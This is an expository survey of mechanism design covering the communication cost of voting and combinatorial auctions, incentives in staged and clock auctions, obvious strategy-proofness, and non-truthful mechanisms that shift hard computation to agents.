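Binary search lets the centre find the winner with less information from the voters. Conitzer's slides include an example with three voters and eight candidates, A to H. The centre first asks the voters for their top four, in no particular order, and they answer ABCD, ABFG and ACEH. A appears on all three lists, so the count will reach a majority by the fourth place. The centre then asks for the top two and gets AD, BF and CH. No candidate appears twice, so it asks for the top three and gets ACD, BFG and CEH.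 C appears twice and wins. The centre never learns whether the first voter prefers A to D, because the outcome doesn't depend on it.

The first question takes one bit per candidate. Each answer halves the number of candidates whose place still matters, so each question takes half as many bits as the one before. With 64 candidates, a voter sends 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 126 bits, less than half the length of a full ranking. An election with *n* voters and *m* candidates takes at most 2*nm* bits, while full rankings take about *nm* log₂ *m*, so the ratio between them grows only slowly with the number of candidates.

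*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) compares eleven voting rules in this way. For each rule it gives a method of asking and a lower bound on the communication any method needs. The method matches the bound, up to a constant factor, for every rule except maximin and the single transferable vote, so no other method would improve much on binary search for Bucklin. For the Borda rule, which awards points according to position, asking in stages can't improve on asking for full rankings by more than a constant factor.

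Fewer messages can also mean more computing for the centre. *Vote Elicitation*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, studies a centre that wants to collect no more votes than it needs. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes on, deciding whether it is safe to stop is NP-complete. Under the other rules they study, that decision is easy. But for all of these except plurality, in which each voter names one candidate, deciding how to elicit votes effectively is NP-complete, even if the centre has correctly guessed how everybody will vote. The binary search for Bucklin avoids this problem by following a fixed procedure, though it may ask for more than the minimum in a particular election.

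### Asking about prices

In a combinatorial auction, the centre can ask bidders what they would buy at given prices. Suppose three bidders compete for items A, B and C, and the centre quotes prices of 30, 20 and 20. The first bidder would buy A, the second would buy B and C together, and the third would buy nothing. The centre then knows that this allocation maximises social welfare, after hearing three answers instead of the 21 values in a full set of reports.

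At these prices, no bidder could profit more from a different bundle, so no other allocation would raise the bidders' total profit. Total value is that profit plus the prices of the items allocated. Those prices already add up to the maximum, 70, because every item is sold. No other allocation can therefore have a higher total value.

The centre still has to find suitable prices. In iBundle, an auction that David Parkes and Lyle Ungar designed in 2000, each bidder faces its own price for each bundle, starting at zero. In every round, bidders bid on their most profitable bundles, and the centre finds the best allocation of those bids. If a bidder who is still active gets nothing, the centre raises that bidder's prices for the bundles it bid on before the next round. Bidders never have to state a value for a bundle they have no prospect of winning.

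Wolfram Conen and Sandholm proposed a more general method in 2001. A program called an elicitor chooses each question based on earlier answers, and stops when it can determine the allocation and the payments. Conitzer reports that when Benoît Hudson and Sandholm tested this on combinatorial auctions in 2004, the elicitor needed only a small fraction of the bidders' full preference information. But with 40 items, even one per cent of a single bidder's full report is about 11 billion values.

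### A limit that no number of stages can remove

Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that finding the best allocation of *m* items between two bidders with arbitrary preferences can require at least C(*m*, *m*/2) bits of communication, where C(*m*, *m*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the items. That is 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 138 billion for 40. This minimum holds for any number of stages, even if both bidders are honest.

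Their argument uses a fooling set, a collection of cases that must all lead to different exchanges of messages. One version needs only bidders with simple valuations. Let *m* be even, and suppose a bidder values any bundle with fewer than half of the items at 0 and any bundle with more than half at 1. A bundle with exactly half of the items may be worth either 0 or 1. A bidder's type is then a list of C(*m*, *m*/2) bits, one for each bundle of half the items, so there are 2^C(*m*, *m*/2) possible types. With four items, a type is six bits, one for each pair of items.

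For each type *v*, define a partner type *v*\*, which values a bundle at 1 if *v* values the remaining items at 0, and at 0 if *v* values them at 1. Suppose bidder 1 has type *v* and bidder 2 has type *v*\*. However the centre divides the items between them, the total value is 1, because one bidder values their bundle at 1 and the other values theirs at 0.

Take another type *w*, with its own partner *w*\*, and suppose that the pairs (*v*, *v*\*) and (*w*, *w*\*) produced the same messages from start to finish. Then the mixed pairs (*v*, *w*\*) and (*w*, *v*\*) would produce those messages too. Each bidder sees only its own type and the messages so far, so at every step bidder 1 would send the same message with type *v* as with type *w*, and bidder 2 would send the same message with *v*\* as with *w*\*. The centre would therefore choose the same allocation in all four cases.

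That allocation can't be the best one for both mixed pairs. Since *v* and *w* differ, some bundle of half the items is worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Say it is worth 1 to *v*. Then in the pair (*v*, *w*\*), giving this bundle to bidder 1 and the rest to bidder 2 yields a total of 2. To match this, the centre must choose an allocation in which bidder 1's bundle is worth 1 to *v* and 0 to *w*. But in the pair (*w*, *v*\*), the same allocation is worth 0 to both bidders, while giving everything to one of them would yield 1.

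So each type *v*, together with its partner, must produce a different sequence of messages. This requires at least 2^C(*m*, *m*/2) sequences, at least one of which must contain C(*m*, *m*/2) or more bits.

Asking in stages can at best roughly halve the communication for these bidders. With 20 items, two full reports take 369,512 bits. If only bidder 1 reports and bidder 2 then picks the best division, the exchange takes 184,776 bits.

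Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. The same argument shows that any method that guarantees more than half of the highest possible welfare needs at least as many bits. The centre can guarantee exactly half simply by selling all the items as one lot to the higher bidder. For more than two bidders, Nisan and Segal have a weaker bound for beating the single lot. With three bidders, it gives less than one bit for 20 items, about 5,000 bits for 200, and more than 300 million for 400.

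They also show that any exchange of messages that finds the best allocation must reveal enough to construct prices that support it, as the quoted prices did in the example with three bidders. In general, these prices differ from bidder to bidder, and the price of a bundle need not be the sum of the prices of its items. Replacing an auction such as iBundle with a method that never mentions prices therefore doesn't avoid revealing this information.

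The bound is for the worst case, and an actual auction may be much easier. Nisan and Segal partly answer this by constructing probability distributions under which even average communication grows exponentially, though they don't claim that such distributions are realistic. Which preferences the centre can rule out beforehand matters more. If the items are substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one never makes a bidder give up another, then one price per item is enough, and the centre can find the prices with communication that grows only polynomially. Airlines that need a landing slot and a take-off slot together do not fit this assumption.

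A slightly weaker assumption is that each extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has. Under this assumption, any method that guarantees more than 97.5 per cent of the maximum for 20 items still needs 184,755 bits. But the centre can guarantee half the maximum by offering the items one at a time and giving each to the bidder who says it adds the most value. With two bidders, the bidders report 40 numbers in total.

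### Models that guess the rest

A centre that can't rule out any preferences for certain can still guess which ones are likely. Researchers have used machine learning to estimate a bidder's values for many bundles from answers about a few, and some now use language models for this.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, give each bidder a program, or proxy, that talks to the bidder and deals with the auctioneer. The proxy keeps a list of bundles with a value for each, and assumes any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. The auctioneer computes an allocation and prices from all the lists, then asks each proxy whether its bidder is satisfied. Proxies for unsatisfied bidders update their lists, and the process repeats until every bidder is satisfied.

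Huang and colleagues compare their designs with an older kind of proxy that learns by a fixed procedure. When its bidder prefers another bundle at the current prices, this proxy asks what the bundle is worth. It then removes items one at a time, asking for the value after each removal, until only the items that matter are left. A bidder who cares about five bundles of 20 items may have to answer about 100 questions.

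In the simplest new design, a language model reads a description of the auction and the conversation so far, then chooses the next question itself. Another design also estimates the values of bundles the bidder has not mentioned. It reduces each estimate by a quarter because an overestimate could make the bidder pay too much. The most elaborate design begins with an open question in ordinary language. The best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with up to five times fewer questions than the older proxy.

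The bidders in these experiments were also language models, each answering from a short written description of a person's tastes. That probably favours the new proxies, because preferences that fit into a short description are the kind that another language model can guess. The comparison also counts questions, and a reply in ordinary language can contain much more than a single value, though such a reply may still be easier for a person to give. The results don't conflict with Nisan and Segal's bound, which concerns bidders whose preferences may follow no pattern, and a proxy that guesses would not help such bidders.

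*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies the idea to problems such as allocating university courses, where students want combinations of courses. It reports better allocations and less mental effort for participants. It recommends testing such a proxy carefully before any university adopts it, as was done with the course-assignment mechanism that the paper builds on.

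## What does asking in stages do to the incentive to answer honestly?

The savings from asking in stages depend on honest answers. A direct mechanism with dominant strategies gives agents an incentive to be honest whatever they expect of each other. Asking in stages weakens this incentive because it lets agents react to one another.

### What a question gives away

Conitzer describes an auction of one item to two bidders as a series of yes-or-no questions. The centre asks bidder 1 whether her value is above 4. If she says yes, it asks bidder 2 whether his is above 6, and if she says no, whether his is above 2. Nobody tells bidder 2 her answer, but if he knows the rules, he can infer it from the question he gets. The centre saves communication by basing each question on earlier answers, so it can hide only what its questions don't imply.

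Suppose the centre runs a second-price auction by asking Alice for her value, telling Bob her answer, and then asking Bob for his value. Alice's value is 8. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, consider a Bob who reports 9 if Alice reports 8, and 1 otherwise. Alice loses if she answers honestly, but if she reports 9, she wins, pays 1 and gains 7. Honesty is therefore no longer a dominant strategy, although this auction picks the same winner and price as the sealed-bid version when both bidders are honest.

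If Bob reports his true value, his report doesn't depend on what Alice said, so she faces the same choice as a sealed bidder. The same reasoning applies to any staged version of a direct mechanism with dominant strategies. Honest agents' answers depend only on their types and the questions. If everyone else is honest and Alice answers as if her type were *r*, the centre reaches the outcome and payments that the direct mechanism would produce if she reported *r*. She can't gain from that report in the direct mechanism, so she can't gain here, and honesty is an ex post equilibrium. For this to hold, the centre must reject answers that fit no single type and keep asking until it knows the payments as well as the outcome.

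### Two auctions at once

Bob's plan doesn't benefit him, so Alice might reasonably ignore the possibility. Conitzer also gives an example in which threats are profitable. Two rising-price auctions, for items A and B, run at the same time, with bids in steps of 1. Bidder 1 values A at 30 and B at 20. Bidder 2 values A at 20 and B at 30. Each values the pair at the sum of the two values, and each knows the other's values. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 wins B, each at a price of about 20. Each earns about 10, and the total value is 60.

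Suppose instead that bidder 1 bids 1 on B and nothing on A, but will bid up to his true values on both items if bidder 2 starts bidding on B. Bidder 2 does the same with the items reversed. Each then gets the item he values less for a price of 1 and earns 19. The total value falls to 40, and the seller receives 2 instead of about 40. Neither bidder gains by deviating, because if bidder 1 bids on A, bidder 2 competes for both items, and bidder 1 wins A at a price of about 20, for a profit of 10.

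This threat is believable because carrying it out means bidding honestly. Honest bidding by both is still an ex post equilibrium, but a bidder who faces this rival and bids honestly from the start earns 10 when he could have earned 19. In two sealed second-price auctions, by contrast, a bidder never earns less by bidding honestly, whatever the rival does. The arrangement works only if bidders know a good deal about each other's values and can see each other's bids.

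A centre could try to keep the bids secret, but Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) point out in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* that the agents must then trust the centre not to leak them. They also know of only one mechanism, for selling several copies of each item, that has dominant strategies because its messages are private.

### What honesty adds to the communication

For a given social choice function, one can ask how many bits it takes

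- to compute the outcome if everyone is honest (the plain cost),
- to compute the outcome and payments that make honesty an ex post equilibrium (the ex post cost),
- to do the same with honesty as a dominant strategy (the dominant cost).

Making honesty an ex post equilibrium takes at least as much communication as computing the outcome with agents who are assumed to be honest, and making it a dominant strategy takes at least as much as that. The dominant-strategy requirement increases communication at most exponentially, because the agents can always replace an exchange in stages with a single round of long messages. In a single round no agent can react to another, so honesty is a dominant strategy whenever it is an ex post equilibrium, and the payments add little to the communication.

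In 2009, Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal found an exponential gap for Bayes-Nash honesty. For ex post honesty, they found only a function that needed one extra bit, and they asked how far the ex post cost can exceed the plain cost. Babaioff, Blumrosen and others later found functions where the cost grows in proportion to the number of agents. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that the gap can be exponential with only two agents.

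In their construction there are *n* + 1 possible outcomes. Bob's type is a string of *n* bits, and he doesn't care which outcome occurs. Alice's type includes a number *i* from 1 to *n*, and only outcomes *i* and *i* + 1 are tolerable to her. She also has one of four attitudes to them:

| Alice's attitude | Outcome if Bob's bit *i* is 0 | Outcome if Bob's bit *i* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers *i* by a tiny amount | *i* | *i* |
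| Prefers *i* + 1 by a tiny amount | *i* + 1 | *i* |
| Prefers *i* + 1 by slightly less than 2^*i* | *i* + 1 | *i* |
| Prefers *i* + 1 by slightly more than 2^*i* | *i* + 1 | *i* + 1 |

The outcome is easy to compute. Alice announces which of the 4*n* types she has, and Bob replies with bit *i*. With *n* = 1,000, Alice sends 12 bits and Bob sends 1.

The payments are harder. Alice's payment can depend only on the outcome and Bob's string, because if two of her types got the same outcome but paid different amounts, the one paying more would pretend to be the other. If bit *i* is 0, the two nearly indifferent types get different outcomes, so outcomes *i* and *i* + 1 must cost almost exactly the same, or one of these types would lie. If bit *i* is 1, the two types that strongly prefer *i* + 1 get different outcomes, so *i* + 1 must cost about 2^*i* more than *i*.

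The price therefore rises by 2^*i* from outcome *i* to the next if the *i*th bit of Bob's string is 1, and otherwise stays the same. If his string is 1011 and outcome 1 is free, outcomes 1 to 5 cost about 0, 2, 2, 10 and 26. The last price, 2 + 8 + 16, is enough to work out the whole string.

Now let *n* = 1,000 and suppose some mechanism with the right payments uses *c* bits. If we run it twice with the same Bob, once with an Alice who always gets outcome 1 and once with an Alice who always gets outcome 1,001, the difference between her two payments reveals all 1,000 of Bob's bits. So 2*c* must be at least 1,000, and the mechanism needs at least 500 bits, whereas 13 would be enough if people never lied. In general, the number of bits needed grows like log *n* without incentive constraints and like *n* with ex post ones.

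Alice's values in the example range from 2^−1000 to more than 2^1000, which is unrealistic. Rubinstein and colleagues note that something like this is unavoidable when the function maximises welfare, because Fadel and Segal showed that the payments require little extra communication if all values are numbers of modest precision. Bob's type must also be long, because otherwise both agents could report their full types. But the function itself can be a natural one. With suitable preferences for Bob, it picks the outcome with the highest social welfare, and Alice's payments differ from VCG payments only by an amount she can't influence.

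Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, independently found a similar construction, and both papers appeared on the same day. They also give an example with three agents that doesn't rely on an enormous number of possible prices. The outcome depends on a single position in Bob's and Charlie's lists of bits, but Alice's payment depends on whether the lists have a 1 in common anywhere, which takes a long exchange to determine. They also show that computing payments takes little extra communication in many cases. This is true when there are few possible outcomes and the outcome rule fixes the payments up to a constant. It is also often true when agents care only about average profit, because the centre can then charge a random amount that is right on average.

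### What it costs to rule out every threat

Rubinstein and colleagues also prove that the communication needed for dominant-strategy implementation can be exponential in the communication needed for ex post implementation. They start from a case where dominant-strategy implementation takes little communication. A seller wants to split an even number of items, *m*, equally between Alice and Bob. For every way of dividing the items into two halves, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. Alice cares about only one division, and values one half of it at 4 and the other at 1. Welfare is highest if Bob gets the half he wants from Alice's division.

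If the centre asks Alice for her favourite half and Bob always claims the half she names, she has a reason to name the other one. The centre can prevent this by asking her only for the division, so that Bob chooses a half without knowing which one she prefers. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for Alice, because any other division would give her nothing.

With two such lots, this remedy fails. Alice names a division of each lot, and Bob chooses a half of each. Suppose Bob gives her the worse half of each lot if she names her true divisions, but the better half of the first lot if she names a false division of the second. Honesty earns her 1 + 1 = 2, and lying earns her 4 + 0 = 4, because Bob's choice in the first lot depends on what she says about the second. With 20 items in each lot, the staged exchange takes 36 bits, while a complete report from Bob takes 184,756. Rubinstein and colleagues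 prove that any mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy needs at least a constant fraction of the bits in Bob's full report, whose length grows nearly as fast as 2^*m*.

Bob gives up items worth 5 to him to behave like this, so a designer may decide that protection against him isn't worth having. But dominant strategies also require more communication in markets where bidders could have reasons to threaten each other. Dobzinski and colleagues study two kinds of auction that economists consider easy. When the units for sale are identical and each extra one is worth less to a bidder, the communication needed to find the best allocation of *m* units grows like a power of log *m* in ex post equilibrium, and at least like *m* log *m* in dominant strategies. When the items are different but substitutes, so that one price per item is enough, the communication needed is polynomial in *m*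 in ex post equilibrium and exponential in dominant strategies.

For identical units, a dominant-strategy mechanism with little communication can get within any chosen percentage of the best welfare. For substitutes, Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proves that the share of the best welfare such a mechanism can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of items grows, if it uses polynomial communication and no randomness. The proven decline is slow. The ratio of the best welfare to the guaranteed welfare grows at least like the seventh root of *m*/log *m*, which is still below 5 for a million items, leaving aside an unknown constant. So the theorem doesn't show that an auction of 50 items must go badly. Randomness also helps. For two bidders who gain less from each extra item the more they already have, Qiu constructs a randomized mechanism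 that guarantees about 62 per cent of the best welfare.

Qiu explains why requiring dominance loses so much of the savings from asking in stages. A mechanism can protect Alice from Bob's threats either by guaranteeing her a good result whatever he does after she speaks, or by making him commit before he learns what she said. In both cases, later answers can no longer depend much on earlier ones, and that dependence produced the savings.

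### When stages make honesty easier to see

Yet people bid more honestly in a rising-price auction than in its sealed equivalent. In the rising-price, or clock, auction, the price rises automatically and each bidder decides only when to leave for good. Laboratory subjects tend to overbid in sealed second-price auctions and make smaller mistakes with a clock. The clock format also prevents the threats described above. While Alice is still in the auction, the others learn only that she hasn't left, and once she leaves, nothing they do can affect her. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy even though the auction has many stages.

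*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) offers an explanation for why the clock auction is easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where an agent might first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has such a strategy.

Suppose Ann values the painting at 10 and the clock shows 7. If she leaves, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at 10, she gets nothing at worst. Once the price is above 10, staying can't gain her anything and might lose her money. She can therefore always see what to do without thinking about what the others plan to do.

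With sealed bids, Ann might win at a price of 2 and gain 8 if she bids 11, and she might lose and gain nothing if she bids 10. The best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty isn't obviously dominant. To see that she should bid 10, Ann has to notice that whenever a bid of 11 wins at 2, a bid of 10 would also win at 2. Li proves that an agent who knows the possible results of each strategy, but can't compare them case by case, will recognise a strategy as dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant.

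The revelation principle's reduction to one-step mechanisms fails for obvious dominance. The clock auction is obviously strategy-proof, but its direct version, the sealed second-price auction, is not. *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games* (Xiong, 2024) shows that, under obvious dominance, staged mechanisms can implement social choice functions that one-step mechanisms can't, though this isn't true for dominant strategies or the usual Bayesian equilibria. A designer who considers only direct mechanisms will miss these functions.

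Clock auctions also require less trust in the seller, who never learns the winner's limit and so can't invent a rival bid just below it. Li proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly what a centre can when it can only make each agent promises that the agent could catch it breaking. Bidders have some reason to be wary of assurances. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that Google wrongly claimed that bidding one's value was a dominant strategy in its advertising auctions.

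Li tested the theory on 144 students in groups of four. In the first five rounds, the closing price of the sealed second-price auction differed from the price honest bidding would have produced by $8.04 on average, compared with $3.19 for the clock auction. In the next five rounds, the differences were $4.99 and $1.77. With honest bidding, the winner's expected profit was only about $4. The students also shared out prizes of known value in order of priority. When they picked in turn, 7 per cent of games ended differently from honest play, compared with 36 per cent when they submitted ranked lists in advance.

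These comparisons change several things at once. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reviews a later experiment in which some subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock play it out. Like the ordinary sealed auction, this one is not obviously strategy-proof, but it removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed and clock auctions. Letting subjects bid live on the clock removed another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals left accounted for almost 40 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the auction looks rather than from its stages.

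Zhang suggests that people find the right bid by comparing it with its neighbours. Bids of 10 and 11 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid lies between them, and in the clock auction bidders face this comparison at every step. Zhang also notes that hard games can count as simple under Li's definition. If White has a winning strategy in chess, for example, the game is obviously strategy-proof for White.

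Obvious strategy-proofness also limits what a mechanism can do. Suppose a buyer wants the cheapest of two routes across a network, and the owner of each link has a cost that is either low or high. An obviously strategy-proof mechanism can find the cheapest route if one route has one link and the other has two, but *New Constructions of Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2023) shows that none can if both have two links. Depending on the other owners' costs, the first owner the centre asks may lose the sale after honestly reporting a low cost, and may win it at a profit after claiming a high one. VCG finds the cheapest route in both networks.

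Running clocks for several items brings back the problem of the parallel auctions, because a bidder who leaves one clock reveals something while still competing on another. Ron's *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) shows that, even if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, no deterministic obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee more welfare than a clock auction that sells all the items as one lot, provided that bidders can neither lose money nor be paid. With two bidders, that guarantee is half of the best possible welfare, however much the bidders communicate. In Conitzer's example, the single lot would go to one of the bidders for a total value of 50 instead of 60. Li cites a more favourable result for average welfare. If the items are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof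 mechanism that achieves at least half of the best expected welfare, however many bidders there are.

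## How can a non-truthful mechanism hand a hard problem to an agent?

Designers of staged mechanisms give up the single report but still want honest answers. Conitzer and Sandholm also question whether a designer should insist on honesty. Conitzer gives the example of a fruit auction in which the designer wants to sell the apple to a bidder called Al for $2.50. Al could then do better by submitting a particular false combination of bids on the apple, banana, grapefruit and tangerine. A designer who insists on honesty therefore drops the plan and settles for something worse. If Al would never have found that combination, the designer gained nothing by dropping the plan.

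A designer who wants a truthful mechanism has to remove every profitable lie, however hard it is to find. In the setting that Conitzer and Sandholm constructed, this requires solving an NP-complete problem. If the designer allows profitable lies, one of the agents has to solve the problem instead.

### A manager, a director and a network of friends

Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, retell the construction as a story about a company that has *n* employees and needs a team of *k* of them. Everybody knows who is friends with whom. A team in which no two people are friends corresponds to an independent set in graph theory.

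Agent 1 is a manager. She gets a utility of 1 if the team is an independent set and 0 if it isn't. She may also have one favourite team, and she gets 3 more if the company picks it. Agent 2 is the director of human resources, who likes friends to work together. He gets 2 if the team includes at least one pair of friends and 0 otherwise. He has no private information and reports nothing. The total of their utilities depends on the team as follows:

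| Team chosen | No two members are friends | Some members are friends |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's favourite | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Any other team | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The manager's type is her favourite team, or that she has none. With *N* possible teams, she has *N* + 1 possible types, which the construction makes equally likely. If there are 40 employees and teams of 10, *N* is 847,660,528, but she can state her type in 30 bits. Communication is therefore easy here, and only the computing can be hard.

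Conitzer proves the following theorem for a centre that wants to maximise social welfare and can use neither payments nor randomisation. Running any optimal truthful mechanism is NP-complete for the centre, but it can quickly run a non-truthful mechanism in which finding a profitable lie is NP-complete for the manager, the only agent who reports anything. Welfare is strictly higher than under the optimal truthful mechanism if a profitable lie exists and she misses it, and the same otherwise. Because she has no one else's behaviour to predict, the theorem holds for both dominant strategies and Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

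### Why the truthful mechanism is hard to run

If the centre knew that the manager had a favourite team, it would choose that team, which gives a total of 4 or 5, while no other team gives more than 2. If it knew that she had no favourite, it would choose a team with friends in it, which gives 2. The centre and the manager disagree only in this second case, because she would rather have an independent set.

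One truthful mechanism gives the manager her favourite team if she has one and otherwise gives her an independent set, if there is one. She has no reason to lie, because it always does what is best for her. It falls short of the best possible welfare only when she has no favourite, and then by 1, so its expected loss is at most 1/(*N* + 1). If a truthful mechanism instead refuses some favourite team, total welfare when the manager has that favourite drops from at least 4 to at most 2, so the expected loss is at least 2/(*N* + 1). Every optimal truthful mechanism must therefore grant every favourite.

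If some team *X* is an independent set, a manager with no favourite can claim that *X* is her favourite, and the centre will give it to her. To keep her honest, the centre must give her an independent set when she admits that she has no favourite. So every optimal truthful mechanism works like the one just described.

The centre must therefore be able to find an independent set of *k* people in any network of friends, or establish that there is none. Like choosing the winners of a combinatorial auction, this is at least as hard as set packing. A set packing problem becomes a problem about teams if we treat each bundle as a person and call two bundles friends when they share an item. An independent set of *k* people is then a choice of *k* bundles that don't overlap. Anyone who could run the optimal truthful mechanism quickly could solve set packing by reporting "no favourite" and checking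 whether the resulting team includes friends.

### The easy alternative

In the non-truthful mechanism, the centre still grants every favourite, but if the manager reports that she has none, it picks a team that includes friends. This is easy, because the centre can take any two friends and add any *k* − 2 other people.

A manager with a favourite should still be honest, because honesty gives her 3 or 4 and a lie gives her at most 1. A manager without a favourite gets 0 if she is honest, and the only lie that helps her is to name an independent set as her favourite. To do that she has to find one, which is the problem the centre no longer solves. If she succeeds, the total is 1, the same as under the truthful mechanism. If she fails, the company forms a team with friends in it, and the total is 2.

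The conversion in the proof of the revelation principle makes the centre work out the best report for a manager with no favourite. That report is a lie that names an independent set, so the centre has to find one. The result is the computationally hard truthful mechanism.

For example, suppose *k* = 2 and there are four employees, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, where *a* is friends with *b*, *b* with *c*, and *c* with *d*. Of the six possible pairs, only *ac*, *ad* and *bd* are independent sets. The manager has seven equally likely types. The table gives the total utility for each type.

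| Manager's type | Optimal truthful mechanism | Non-truthful, she finds the lie | Non-truthful, she never finds it | Truthful, centre never picks an independent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite is *ac*, *ad* or *bd* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Favourite is *ab*, *bc* or *cd* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No favourite | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected welfare | 28/7 = 4 | 28/7 = 4 | 29/7 ≈ 4.14 | 23/7 ≈ 3.29 |

The last column shows a truthful mechanism that needs no search. The centre refuses every favourite that is an independent set, so the manager can't obtain one by lying. Conitzer expects a centre that can't run the optimal truthful mechanism to fall back on a truthful mechanism like this one, which is easier to run but yields less. The easy non-truthful mechanism is then better than any truthful mechanism the centre can run, and at least as good as the optimal truthful one.

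### What the theorem claims, and who pays

Conitzer argues that "if agents do solve the NP-complete problem, nothing is lost", and that something is gained if they don't, so the argument doesn't assume that agents are unable to solve NP-complete problems.

He also distinguishes the idea from approximately truthful mechanisms, in which agents can gain a little by lying but may not bother. If agents do respond to small gains, such a mechanism may lose its good properties completely. In the example with the manager, the designer keeps the welfare of the best truthful mechanism even if the manager fully exploits her opportunity.

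Welfare rises, but the manager is worse off. When she has no favourite and fails to find the lie, she gets 0 instead of 1, and the director gets 2 instead of 0. In the example with four employees, her expected utility falls from 22/7 to 21/7 and the director's rises from 6/7 to 8/7. This is a gain under the theorem because social welfare gives both agents equal weight. If the company cared more than twice as much about the manager's utility as about the director's, it would count her failure as a loss.

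A manager who is good at searching, or can pay for software that is, would get 1 where a less capable manager gets 0. Neither gets less than 0, so no one would do better by refusing to take part. Conitzer mentions that the mechanism meets this condition.

### What failure looks like and what searching costs

Othman and Sandholm point out that an agent who can't find the best lie may submit its best guess at a profitable lie, or something arbitrary, instead of the truth. This makes no difference for the manager with no favourite. If she names a team that includes friends, she gets that team and the total is 2, the same as if she had been honest. The total falls to 1 only if she names an independent set.

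A manager who does have a favourite team can lower the total by misreporting strategically. If she wants *ab* and reports *ac*, the total is 1 instead of 5. The same misreport would do as much harm under the truthful mechanism, but there she has no reason to think that lying might help her. Othman and Sandholm assume that agents whose best report is the truth will report truthfully, and suggest that the centre could publish a list of those types. Here the centre would only need to announce that anyone with a favourite team should name it.

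The theorem also leaves out the effort of searching. *Algorithmic Rationality* credits Conitzer and Sandholm with a point similar to its own, but in Halpern and Pass's argument, computation itself lowers the player's utility. In Conitzer and Sandholm's, the manager's utility depends only on the team, and she either finds an independent set or doesn't.

Suppose we count the cost of searching and assume that a search always finds an independent set. If a search costs the manager 0.8, she carries it out and keeps 0.2, while the director gets 0. If the centre could have done the same search at a cost of 0.1, the truthful mechanism would have left a total of 0.9. So the claim that nothing is lost when the agent succeeds holds only if the agent's search costs no more than the centre's. If the search costs the manager more than 1, she gives up, and the total is 2. The outcome is therefore worst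 for the designer when the search costs her just under 1.

### A version with an oracle

In the team example, anyone with the list of friendships can check a team quickly, and the hard part is choosing which teams to check. Sometimes the checking itself takes a lot of computation. An engineer may have the complete design of a bridge and still need a long simulation to learn whether it will stand.

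Conitzer and Sandholm model such cases with an oracle, which answers one kind of question at a cost per answer. They show that the centre may need to make exponentially many queries to run the optimal truthful mechanism, and that a non-truthful mechanism can shift those queries to one of the agents. As in the other result, the two mechanisms are equally good if the agent can make the queries, and the non-truthful one is strictly better if the agent can't.

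A variant of the team example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are no friendships, and each team either passes or fails a compatibility test. The only way to find out whether a team passes is to run the test, and at most one team passes. The manager likes the passing team and the director likes all the others, with the same utilities as before. By the same reasoning as for independent sets, the optimal truthful mechanism grants every favourite and gives a manager with no favourite the passing team, if there is one. With 40 employees and teams of 10, the centre may have to run 847,660,528 tests to find it.

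Under the non-truthful mechanism, the centre tests one team when the manager reports no favourite. If that team fails, the centre picks it, and if it passes, the centre picks any other team. The manager can look for the passing team herself, but she gains only 1 from finding it, so she won't start looking unless each test takes her almost no effort.

This version, which uses a search with an oracle, has one advantage over the theorem about NP-complete problems. It does not rely on the unproved assumption that no fast method exists for solving those problems. If the results of the tests already run give no information about the remaining ones, any method must run a large share of the tests.

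### Payments and lotteries

Conitzer leaves open whether the theorem extends to mechanisms with payments or randomisation. Payments remove the problem in the team example. Suppose the manager has to pay the director 2 if the company picks her reported favourite and that team is an independent set. If she really wants the team, she is left with 4 − 2 = 2, more than any lie would give her. If she has no favourite, naming an independent set would leave her with 1 − 2 = −1, so she reports having none, and the company picks a team with friends in it.

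Everyone is now honest, the centre never has to look for an independent set, and expected welfare in the example with four employees is 29/7. The non-truthful mechanism achieves this only if the manager fails. The payment of 2 is the VCG payment because it equals the director's loss when the company picks an independent set instead of the team he would like. Any payment between 1 and 4 would also work.

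This holds more generally whenever agents value money in the ordinary way and the designer can charge them freely. VCG then always reaches the highest possible welfare, so no mechanism can produce more when an agent fails. The other half of the theorem could still hold, because VCG can be too hard to run, as it is in large combinatorial auctions. An agent's failure can improve the outcome only if the designer can't use money, as in elections and most school admissions, or wants something other than social welfare.

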